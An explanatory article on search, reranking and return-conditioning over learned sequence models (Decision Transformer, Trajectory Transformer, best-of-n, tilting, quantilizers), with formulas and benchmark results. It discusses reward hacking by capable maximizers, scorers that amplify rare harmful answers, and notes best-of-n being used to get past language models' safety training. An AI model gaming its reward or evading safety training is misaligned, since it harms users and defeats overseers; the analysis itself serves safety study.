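# Search over learned sequence models and the return of reward maximization

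## What sequence models, conditioning and search are

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence by assigning probabilities to the possible next items, based on the items before it. Large language models are the best-known example. Engineers train them on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model does not give a continuation a higher probability because of what that continuation would achieve.

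Search procedures run on top of a sequence model and select among its outputs. A program generates several possible continuations, rates each one and keeps the best. Some of these procedures have been in use for decades. When the rating is a reward, search bears on a long-standing worry among AI safety researchers about systems that choose whatever action brings the highest expected reward. A model that only predicts seemed different from such systems, but it is an open question whether it remains different once search is added.

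### Next-token prediction

Training works one position at a time. The model receives the opening part of a sequence and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An optimization procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which actually followed gets a higher probability. Written out, training maximizes

$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The maximization belongs to training, and what it improves is accuracy on recorded data. When the finished model runs, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole output. The probabilities that a model gives to its outputs in this way, before anyone selects among them, are its base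 distribution.

The sequence can also be a record of what a robot or a game-playing program did, made up of states (the situations it was in), actions (what it did) and rewards (a number after each action that rates the result). Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, wrote such records as a single stream of state, action, reward, next state, and so on. Positions and speeds are continuous, so they sorted each one into bins and gave every bin its own token. A step with $N$ numbers for the state and $M$ for the action takes $N+M+1$ tokens, the last of which is the reward. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on this stream with the same next-token objective.

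The resulting model has learned both how the environment responds to actions and how the recorded player tended to act. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. The Decision Transformer came out of offline reinforcement learning, which is learning to act well from a fixed collection of records without being able to try out actions.

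### Conditioning on a return

The return of a run is the total reward collected over it. The return-to-go at a given step is the part still to come. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, replaced the reward tokens in the record with returns-to-go, so that a run of $T$ steps reads

$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

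Because the records are complete, the total reward that followed each step, called the return-to-go, can be calculated and written in front of that step in the training data. The transformer then learns to predict the action $a_t$ from the return-to-go, the state and a window of earlier steps (30 steps for most of the Atari games the team used). The team found no need to train it to predict states or returns as well.

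To make the model act, a person chooses a target return, say 10. The program feeds the model this target and the starting state, and the model outputs an action. The program carries out the action and subtracts the resulting reward from the target. If the reward is 3, it feeds in 7 with the new state, and it repeats these steps until the run ends. Each output is a prediction of the action that accompanied this much future reward in this state in the records. The procedure never compares two actions or looks for a better one.

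Conditioning is the name for this way of using a model: asking for outputs that fit a given fact, instead of selecting among outputs. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what it amounts to with unlimited data and a perfect fit. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned policy is

$$\pi_f(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(f \mid s,a)}{P_\beta(f \mid s)}.$$

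Here $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the behaviour policy, $f$ is the target return, and the fraction is how often that return follows action $a$ divided by how often it occurs overall. Suppose the recorded player went left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and a return of 10 followed 1% of left turns and 50% of right turns. Conditioning on 10 raises the probability of going right from 10% to about 85%. The other 15% stays on left because left turns were so common in the records and a few of them ended well. If a return of 10 is the only reward available, a maximizer would go right every time.

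On this account conditioning resembles imitating the runs that went well. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary imitator on only the top tenth of the data, ranked by return. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer, with an average score of 56.7 against 56.1. On Atari games, where they used only 1% of the recorded play, the imitator fell far behind, scoring 28.5 against 267.5 on Breakout, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggest that the Decision Transformer also learns from the weaker runs. They also varied the target return, and the return the model obtained rose and fell with it, matching it almost exactly on Pong and two of the simulated robots. An operator can therefore request mediocre play and get it, which is hard to reconcile with a system that always pursues the most reward.

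Choosing the target return can bring maximization back, even though the model still only predicts actions. In an illustration with shortest paths through a small network, Chen and colleagues trained on random walks and then had the model generate the highest return it could at each node before it predicted the action. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar step into a general method. It aims to fix a known weakness of plain conditioning, which cannot join the good opening of one recorded run to the good ending of another. At every step, the method estimates the highest return-to-go that the records contain for the current state and conditions on that estimate.

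Language models work by conditioning too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt as a condition, meaning that the model continues as if the prompt's words had really appeared in the world its training data came from. Someone who wants a competent proof can open the prompt with the heading of a respected textbook, since a competent proof is likely to follow it.

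### The expected-reward maximizer

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with rewards, has a standard definition of the best policy. In the form given by Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete run, $R(\tau)$ is its return, and $p_\pi$ gives the probability of each run when policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the return over all possible runs, weighting each run by its probability, and $\arg\max$ selects the policy with the highest average. At a single decision, an expected-reward maximizer picks the action whose reward, averaged over everything that may follow, is highest.

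People worried about such systems because a capable maximizer may find ways to score well that its designers never wanted, which is called reward hacking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that rates outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that powerful agents that preserve themselves come to compete with people. A conditioned predictor looked different because, in Hubinger and colleagues' account, it makes the best prediction it can at each step and does not shape early outputs to make later predictions easier, unless it is predicting an agent that would do so.

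A conditioned predictor and a reward maximizer follow different procedures but may behave the same way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that conditioning earns the optimal expected return, and so does as well as a maximizer, under three conditions: actions have fixed results, the target equals the best achievable return, and that return occurs in the data with some probability.

### The parts of a search

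Suppose a student asks a language model to explain why the sky is blue. A program has the model write five separate answers, and a second model, trained to grade explanations, scores them 6, 4, 9, 7 and 5. The program sends the student the answer that scored 9 and deletes the others.

Every search has the three parts of this example: a generator that proposes candidates (here, the language model), a scorer that rates them (the grader), and a selection rule that uses the ratings to choose (keep the highest). Each part can change independently. The scorer might be a test that a piece of code must pass, an estimate of future reward, or the language model itself, prompted to judge its own drafts. The rule might accept the first draft that scores above 8 points, or draw a draft at random with better odds for higher scores.

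Reranking, or best-of-n, draws n complete outputs and keeps the top-rated one. Beam search extends several partial outputs at once and keeps a fixed number of the best after each step. Tree search branches from partial outputs, scores the branches, and can drop a branch or return to one it left earlier.

Search can run without a reward. Ordinary beam search scores a sequence by the probability the model gives it, so it returns a very likely sequence. Janner and colleagues replace that probability with predicted reward, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues class the resulting system, the Trajectory Transformer, as a planner and leave it out of their analysis of conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction for a model that predicts what cameras will show. They leave open which of its many possible uses are safe, but they warn against direct planning. If someone uses the model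 to pick whichever action leads to the most happy people on camera, the chosen action may be one that makes people merely look happy there.

### Four questions about a predictor with search

How close a system comes to the expected-reward maximizer depends on the answers to four questions, which apply equally to theorems, experiments and commercial products.

*Is there an explicit score?* The example of the five drafts has one, because the grader assigns points outside the generator. An engineer can inspect those points or replace the grader. The Decision Transformer takes a number as input but does not rate the action it outputs. Other cases are harder to classify. A language model that writes "the third draft is the clearest" has selected a draft without giving a number, and the method of Liu and colleagues scores targets but not actions.

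The definition of the maximizer requires an average over everything that may follow, and neither conditioning nor search automatically takes that average. The following example is from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added. One action always gives a reward of 0.9. The other, a gamble, gives 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The recorded player chose each action half the time. Only the gamble ever gives 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles and gets 0.1 on average. A search can make the same mistake if it imagines twenty futures for each action and keeps the single best one. The gamble will succeed in at least one of its twenty futures about 88% of the time, and the search will then choose it. If the search instead averages each action's twenty futures before comparing the actions, it approximates the maximizer's formula and will almost always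 choose the 0.9.

The number of candidates limits how far selection can move from the base distribution, and how much a mistaken scorer can affect the output. An answer that the generator produces once in a thousand attempts has about a 0.5% chance of appearing among five drafts, and about a 63% chance among a thousand. Conditioning is also limited. By the Bayes formula above, if the target return occurs with probability $\alpha$ in a given state, conditioning on it can multiply the probability of an action by at most $1/\alpha$, and an action that never occurs in the records stays at zero. These limits on conditioning hold for a perfectly fitted model, but a real network can go beyond its data. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues found that a target above the best recorded return sometimes produced better play than any in the records. Shifts from the base distribution are usually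 measured with the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

*Does the same objective persist across steps and tasks?* The grader in the example scores one answer and doesn't affect what the student asks next. At the other extreme would be an agent that works for days and rates every step against one unchanging reward. Reinforcement learning controls part of this range with the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto explains that an agent with a discount factor of 0 is concerned only with the next reward, and that the agent becomes more far-sighted as the factor approaches 1. The discount factor applies within a single task and doesn't determine whether the next task has a new objective. The Decision Transformer keeps a target throughout a run, subtracting each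 reward it receives, and the operator can set a different target for the next run.

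## Mathematical results on sampling and reranking

A selection rule turns the base distribution into a new distribution, and for the simplest rules the new one has an exact formula. With these formulas one can calculate how far a given number of candidates takes a system away from plain prediction at a single decision. Below, $P(y)$ is the probability that the model writes output $y$ for a given prompt, $r(y)$ is the score of that output, and logarithms are natural. If selection changes $P$ into $Q$, the KL divergence is

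$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

This is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed an output's probability, averaged over the outputs that selection returns. It is zero when selection leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Redrawing until the score is high enough

The easiest rule to analyse is rejection sampling. A program draws outputs one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. Let $w$ be the probability that a single draw passes. The program returns a particular passing output $y$ at the first draw with probability $P(y)$. It returns $y$ at the second draw with probability $(1-w)P(y)$, because the first draw has to fail, and so on. The sum is

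$$P(y)+(1-w)P(y)+(1-w)^2P(y)+\dots=\frac{P(y)}{w}.$$

An output below the threshold has probability zero, and a passing output $y$ has probability $P(y)/w$, where $w$ is the probability that an output sampled from the model passes. This is the conditional probability of $y$ given a passing score, so a program that searches in this way returns the same outputs at the same rates as a model that conditions perfectly on a passing score.

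The match also holds when the result of an action depends on luck. In the earlier example of left and right turns, Bayes' rule gave an 85% chance of going right for a target return of 10. Suppose a program instead samples whole runs, discards those with any other return, and copies the first action of the run it keeps. It keeps 5.9% of runs, so it needs about 17 attempts on average, and 85% of the runs it keeps begin with a right turn. The Decision Transformer is meant to give the same result in one pass, without generating runs to discard. Conditioning and search are therefore two ways to compute the same distribution in this case, and neither maximizes return beyond the target.

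Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this rule's output distribution has KL divergence $\log(1/w)$ from the base distribution, and that a sample from it beats a fresh draw from the model with probability $1-w/2$. An engineer who does not know $w$ can estimate the KL from the draw $M$ at which the program stopped, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{M-1}$ (zero for $M=1$) equals the KL on average.

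### How far best-of-n can move the model

Best-of-n fixes the number of draws and lets the quality of the winner vary. It cannot return an output that none of the $n$ draws produced, and the chance that at least one of them is $y$ is at most $nP(y)$. So if $P_n$ is the distribution after selection,

$$P_n(y)\le n\,P(y).$$

The argument assumes nothing about the scorer, so the limit holds even for a scorer that is badly wrong. Suppose a model writes a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the scorer mistakenly gives that answer its highest rating. With $n=1{,}000$, the answer is chosen whenever it appears among the drafts, which happens with probability just under one in a thousand. An operator who handles a million such requests should expect about a thousand harmful answers, compared with about one from the plain model. Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers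 have used best-of-n on purpose to get past the safety training of language models.

The exact distribution depends on rank. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores lower. The winner is $y$ when all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself. If no two outputs tie, this gives

$$P_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

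When $P(y)$ is small, the right-hand side is close to $n\,F(y)^{n-1}P(y)$. With ten draws, an output near the top becomes about ten times as likely, while one at the median falls to about 2% of its former probability. An output near the 77th percentile keeps about the same probability.

The KL divergence follows from the same formula. If every output is so rare that ranks are practically continuous, the rank $v$ of the winner has density $nv^{n-1}$ between 0 and 1, and

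$$D(P_n\,\|\,P)=\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log(nv^{n-1})\,dv=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For several years researchers used this expression as the exact KL of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, so its KL never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, but the formula gives 5.91 for $n=1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$.

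How much the correction matters depends on the prompt. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the KL by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For example, if the model would write any particular essay at most once in a million attempts, the error for ten drafts is below 0.0002. But when the team asked Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was far off even at about 20 draws, because most of the drafts gave the same answer. Earlier comparisons that relied on the formula were therefore unfair to best-of-n, because they overstated its drift.

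A KL value limits how much selection can change anything else about the outputs, including qualities that nobody scored. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit the gain in reward. The same inequality applies to any quantity between 0 and $R$, whose average can change by at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL. Best-of-2 has a KL of at most 0.19, so it can change the share of outputs with a given trait by at most 31 percentage points. From 20 draws on, the KL bound exceeds 2 and the inequality no longer excludes any change. The factor of $n$ still protects against very rare outputs, but not against common faults.

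### A worked example

Scores are easiest to compare across rules when they are uniform between 0 and 1, so that a score of 0.9 means "better than 90% of what the model writes". Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and argue that the assumption is not very restrictive, since an analyst can convert almost any scorer's ratings to ranks. The conversion doesn't change which draft best-of-n picks, because that depends only on the order of the scores.

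The mean of the best of $n$ uniform scores is $n/(n+1)$. Beirami and colleagues give the same expression as the highest possible chance that best-of-n beats a fresh draw, because $n$ of the $n+1$ draws belong to the search and one to the plain model, making the odds $n$ to 1. A program that redraws until the score is in the top 10% returns a score spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, with a mean of 0.95 and a KL divergence from the plain model of $\log 10$. The table compares the two rules at several settings.

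| Rule | Draws per answer | Mean score | KL (nats) | Largest factor on any output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 10 |
| Redraw until in the top 10% | 10 on average | 0.950 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Redraw until in the top 24.6% | 4.1 on average | 0.877 | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| Best-of-26 | 26 | 0.963 | 2.30 | 26 |

With ten draws, redrawing scores higher than best-of-n but moves further from the model. When the two methods have equal KL divergence from the model, best-of-n scores higher, at both 1.40 and 2.30 nats, but needs more than twice as many draws. Beirami and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, recommending best-of-n for preserving the rest of the model's behaviour and redrawing when computation is limited.

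### Exponential tilting, the best trade of score against KL

If an operator wants the highest average score and pays a price $\lambda$ for every nat of KL, the quantity to maximize over distributions $Q$ is $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\lambda D(Q\|P)$. The solution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score:

$$P_\lambda(y)=\frac{P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

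This is exponential tilting. The reason it is optimal takes one line. Substituting the definition of $P_\lambda$ into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\lambda D(Q\,\|\,P)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda D(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $Q$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the expression is largest when $Q=P_\lambda$. A large weight on the KL penalty keeps this distribution close to the model, while a weight near zero moves almost all the probability to the highest-scoring outputs.

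Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a language model towards a reward, has the same objective, which Khalaf and colleagues describe as the standard form of that training problem. Search over a model's outputs and further training of its parameters can thus aim at the same distribution, though neither reaches it exactly. Drawing even one token from $P_\lambda$ would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

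In the uniform example, best-of-n does almost as well as tilting. At a KL of 1.40, tilting has a mean score of 0.9095 and best-of-10 has 0.9091. Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant, Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. With uniform scores, its KL exceeds that of tilting by at most 0.007 nats at the same mean score.

Best-of-n can get a lower mean score than exponential tilting at the same KL when a model has few outputs and their scores are unevenly spaced. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has a KL of about 0.60 and a mean score of 0.28, while tilting with the same KL gets 0.37. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it often returns the middle output, which is little better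 than the worst one. Tilting also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so it puts more weight on the output that scores 0.820.

### Soft best-of-n

The same paper proposes a remedy for this. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ outputs as before, but it then picks one at random, choosing output $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. As it approaches zero the program always takes the top draft, and as it grows the choice becomes an even lottery, which is the same as using the plain model. At a fixed $\lambda$, the output distribution approaches the tilted one as $n$ grows. For scores between 0 and 1 the remaining gap, measured as $D(P_\lambda\|P_{n,\lambda})$, is at most

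$$\frac1n\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

The number of draws needed for a given precision rises steeply as $\lambda$ falls and the choice gets closer to a hard maximum. A thousand draws guarantee a gap below 0.04 nats at $\lambda=0.2$, but the same guarantee takes about 150,000 draws at $\lambda=0.1$.

Softening also tightens the limit on individual outputs. Aminian and colleagues bound the KL by the logarithm of

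$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\lambda}},$$

where scores lie between 0 and $R$. Their proof idea works for single outputs too, so this expression is also the largest factor by which any output can gain. With ten draws, scores between 0 and 1, and $\lambda=1$, the factor is 2.3 instead of 10. As $\lambda$ approaches zero it returns to $n$, and the resulting bound of $\log n$ is looser than the one for plain best-of-n. People who use a softened choice are usually worried about flawed scorers, because strong selection can raise the rating while true quality falls.

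### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor studied limited selection as a safety measure before most of this work on language models, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. She was concerned about agents whose objectives leave something out, such as one that earns money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her alternative, the quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

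If the score is expected utility, this is the same distribution that redrawing produces with the threshold set at the top $q$. Every action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and the rest drop out. Taylor's guarantee follows directly. Let $c(y)\ge0$ be some harm that the utility function leaves out and that nobody knows how to measure. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_y P(y)\,c(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

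Picking at random from the top 10% of the base distribution causes, on average, at most ten times as much damage as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. If the people whose actions make up the base distribution cause an average of $100 of unrecorded damage per decision, the 10% quantilizer causes an average of at most $1,000. Best-of-10 has the same guarantee because it also makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

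Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution. Under that limit, the way to get the most utility is to raise the best action's probability by the full factor, then the next best's, until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does. The best method in the table therefore depends on what is limited. Under a limit on the largest factor, the top-10% rule beats best-of-10 by 0.950 to 0.909. Under a limit on KL, tilting is optimal and best-of-n nearly so. Limiting the factor makes sense for someone who fears rare disasters, and limiting the KL for someone who fears a general drift in behaviour.

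The guarantee holds only if the hidden cost is never negative. If ordinary actions also bring benefits that the score ignores, selection can remove those benefits, and the bound does not include that loss. The guarantee also limits harm only relative to the base distribution. A tenfold increase is acceptable when the average harm is tiny, but may not be when the base distribution includes a small chance of catastrophe. Safety therefore depends on how the designers specify the base distribution, as MIRI acknowledges.

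A common objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they could build a maximizer to do the work, since a maximizer would certainly be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such delegation would be bizarre under its base distribution. This reply depends on the base distribution, and a person with access to a capable optimizer might well consider using it ordinary. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and in settings where common actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

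### Selecting at every step

Repetition weakens every limit described so far. Suppose an output consists of $T$ steps, such as the lines of a proof. At each step a program draws $k$ candidate steps, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. Each choice can multiply the probability of a step by at most $k$. The probability of the whole output is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the factors multiply:

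$$Q(y)\le k^{T}P(y).$$

Reranking $k$ complete outputs of $T$ steps and selecting among $k$ candidates at each step both require the model to generate $k\times T$ steps. Reranking can make an output at most $k$ times as likely, while stepwise selection can make it up to $k^T$ times as likely. With $k=5$ and $T=10$, both methods generate fifty steps, but the limits are 5 and 9,765,625. Stepwise selection needs fifty ratings instead of five, and its scorer has to rate unfinished outputs.

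Reranking five drafts raises the probability of the one-in-a-million harmful answer to at most five in a million. Now suppose the answer consists of ten steps, each with a 25% chance given the steps before it, and the scorer always rates the harmful step highest. Stepwise selection from five candidates picks the harmful step 76% of the time, and picks all ten in a row about 7% of the time. This is below the limit but still an increase of nearly 70,000 times. The increase depends on the harm being spread over many steps. If nine steps were certain and the tenth had a one-in-a-million chance, stepwise selection would increase the probability no more than reranking does, by a factor of 5.

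Beirami and colleagues proved the corresponding result for KL. If a program generates text in blocks and selects each block from $n$ candidates, the KL is at most the average number of blocks multiplied by $\log n-(n-1)/n$. In the example above, the bound rises from 0.8 nats to 8.1. The bound holds however the program scores partial outputs. The researchers who introduced this method argue that, for the selection to be useful, the score should estimate the final reward a partial output will lead to.

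*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a simple model to explain why reranking whole outputs is so weak by comparison. In the model, an output consists of $m$ independent symbols, and its score is the average of their scores. Long outputs nearly all score close to the mean, just as a hundred coin tosses nearly always give about fifty heads. The number of draws that reranking needs to gain a fixed amount over the mean therefore grows exponentially with $m$. By the paper's inequality, a program that generates whole sequences of a hundred tosses needs tens of trillions of them before one is likely to contain at least 90 heads. A program that tosses each coin four times, and keeps a head if there is one, gets about 94 heads from 400 tosses.

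In this model, tilting whole sequences and tilting single symbols give the same distribution once the temperature is adjusted. The two differ only in how well a limited number of draws can approximate it. The paper acknowledges that real text has neither independent tokens nor a score that adds up in this way. Running a large reward model at every token can also take too much computation, so a practical program may select once per block.

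### The limit of many draws

As $n$ approaches infinity, best-of-n puts all its probability on $y_{\max}$, the highest-scoring output to which the model assigns nonzero probability. Its KL divergence from the model approaches $\log(1/P(y_{\max}))$. Aminian and colleagues note that the tilted distribution has the same limit as its temperature falls to zero. Among the outputs the model can produce, the model's probabilities still determine how many draws are needed, but they no longer affect which output is selected.

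The approach to this limit can be uneven. Beirami and colleagues plot a model with five outputs, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. Over the first hundred or so draws, the KL levels off near 1.4 because the program almost always returns the second-best output. It then climbs again, towards 9.2, as the best output starts to appear among the draws. Someone who tested this system with a hundred draws would see stable behaviour and have no warning that it changes by 50,000.

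If the score is the expected reward, the output in the limit is the one an expected-reward maximizer would choose from the same options. If the program instead scores each output by one imagined future, it favours lucky futures in the limit, as in the earlier example of the gamble. Unless the operator cuts off unlikely tokens, a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the options include nearly any text.

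For long outputs, reranking cannot come near this limit in practice. Suppose the best answer has a hundred tokens, each with a one-in-ten chance given the tokens before it. The model writes this answer with probability $10^{-100}$, so no feasible number of complete drafts would contain it. If the scorer could recognize the right token at every position, sampling 44 candidates for each token and keeping the best would produce the whole answer about 38% of the time, while generating only as many tokens as 44 complete drafts.

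## Simulated-control experiments with beam search

The Trajectory Transformer is trained with a single objective but can be run in three ways. Plain beam search imitates the recorded behavior, conditioning on a final state steers the robot to a chosen place, and ranking sequences by predicted reward turns the predictor into a planner that aims for high return. Janner and colleagues tested all three on simulated tasks, and other researchers have since tested newer planners on the same benchmarks.

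### Training on whole trajectories

The network has four layers with four attention heads each, and training takes 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. Each step of a record is encoded as tokens for its state, action and reward, plus one that Janner and colleagues added for the return-to-go. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 state numbers and 3 action numbers, so one step takes 16 tokens. Each token has 100 possible values, and the team compared two ways of setting them. Uniform bins divide the range from the lowest to the highest recorded value into equal intervals. Quantile bins each hold 1% of the recorded values, which gives finer resolution where the data are dense.

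The next-token objective also covers the reward and return-to-go tokens. The network therefore learns to predict a reward the same way it learns to predict the angle of a knee, and nothing in training pushes its predicted actions towards high rewards.

Planning depends on how accurate the predictions remain over many steps. On a simulated humanoid, the team generated sequences of 100 steps that viewers could not tell from real ones. An established alternative, a group of networks that each predict one step ahead, lost accuracy after a few dozen steps despite the team's efforts to tune it.

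### Three ways to decode

In the simplest version, the program runs ordinary beam search from the current state, ranking sequences by probability. When the sequences are long enough, the robot carries out the first action of the most probable one, and the program searches again from the new state. This is imitation, since the program looks for the continuation most typical of the records. After training on expert runs, it reached 104% of the expert's score on Hopper and 109% on Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

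To train the network to reach goals, the team moved the final state of each training run to the front of the sequence, so that the network predicts every state and action given where the run ended. To send the robot to a particular place, a person puts that place first in the sequence. The method conditions on a state, whereas the Decision Transformer conditions on a return, and it needs no rewards. In a maze game with layouts that were new to the network, it reached 94% of the goals.

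To maximize reward, the program keeps the beam search but sorts by a different number. In the invented example below, a walking robot has four possible actions. The last column is the predicted reward for the step plus the predicted reward still to come.

| Action | Probability | Probability given the chosen final state | Predicted reward, now and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | 0.60 | 0.20 | 21 |
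| Long step | 0.30 | 0.10 | 29.5 |
| Jump | 0.09 | 0.69 | 18 |
| Dive | 0.01 | 0.01 | 69 |

For imitation, the program sorts by the first column and picks the short step. If the chosen final state is the top of a ledge, it sorts by the second column and picks the jump. In the reward version, it first uses the probabilities to draw candidates, such as the three most likely actions. It then sorts them by the last column, which is the only step where the objective changes, and picks the long step.

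In the experiments, the program kept 256 partial plans. It extended each plan by sampling every number in the action from its 20 most likely values and taking the most likely next state. It then ranked the extended plans by their total predicted reward so far plus the predicted return-to-go, kept the best 256, and continued until the plans were 15 steps long. For Hopper, the final set of plans contained roughly 61,000 tokens, all used to choose one action. Choosing an action could take several seconds, which is too slow for most real robots.

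This procedure differs from an expected-reward maximizer in two ways. First, the program follows only the most likely next state, so it rates each plan on one future instead of an average over futures. This matters little in these simulators, where actions have fixed results. Second, the return-to-go estimate describes what the recorded player went on to earn, so the search maximizes over 15 steps and assumes that the recorded player takes over afterwards.

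### Why likelihood still chooses the candidates

The dive shows why the program does not rank all possible actions by predicted reward. The records contain almost no dives, so the figure of 69 is a guess. A program that searched all actions for the highest predicted reward would repeatedly pick such errors, because overestimates move bad actions to the top. Janner and colleagues compare the problem to finding adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Planners that treat the action sequence as a set of free variables are vulnerable to this problem. Drawing candidates from the model's predictions keeps the search close to what the recorded player did, and the team argues that this makes the explicit safeguards of other offline methods unnecessary.

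The argument is plausible, but the team did not test it by lifting the restriction and measuring the damage. The restriction is also looser than it may sound, because it is based on rank, not probability. Allowing 20 values for each of Hopper's three action numbers leaves 8,000 possible actions in every state, even where the recorded player nearly always did the same thing. Sampling rarely picks the unlikely actions, but the program samples for hundreds of plans and selects among them at each of the 15 steps, so the shifts away from the base distribution multiply.

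### Control as inference

To justify the new sort key, Janner and colleagues appeal to control as inference, a framework that turns the choice of good actions into a question about probabilities. Sergey Levine, one of the three, described it in a 2018 tutorial. The framework adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable $O_t$ to each step, which is 1 if the step was optimal, and defines its probability by the reward $r_t$:

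$$P(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=e^{r_t}.$$

Rewards must first be shifted so that none is above zero. The probability that every step of a run $\tau$ is optimal is then the exponential of its return. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of runs one should expect on learning that every step was optimal:

$$P(\tau\mid O_1=\dots=O_T=1)\;\propto\;P(\tau)\,e^{\sum_t r_t}.$$

Planning becomes conditioning on optimality. The log-probability that a step is optimal equals its reward, so replacing a step's log-probability with its log-probability of optimality means sorting by reward.

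The distribution on the right is exponential tilting with $\lambda=1$, and it contains the factor $P(\tau)$. The Trajectory Transformer leaves that factor out when it ranks candidates and uses the model's probabilities only to draw them, so the framework motivates the method but doesn't describe it exactly. Among the candidates it draws, the method behaves like tilting at a temperature near zero.

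Leaving log-probability out of the score matters less than restricting the candidates. If the program in the example considered all four actions and added log-probability to reward, the dive would still score higher, at 69 − 4.6 = 64.4 against 29.5 − 1.2 = 28.3 for the long step, because a penalty of a few nats is too small to offset an overestimate of about forty points. Restricting the candidates prevents the program from choosing the dive at all.

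### Results on the locomotion tasks

The team tested the planner on D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs for offline reinforcement learning. The locomotion tasks use three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), with three kinds of data for each. "Medium" data come from a half-trained controller, "medium-replay" data include everything that controller did while learning, and "medium-expert" data mix runs from half-trained and expert controllers. Scores are scaled so that a random controller gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

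Over the nine datasets, behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation, averaged 47.7 and the Decision Transformer 74.7. Conservative Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action, averaged 77.6. The Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9.

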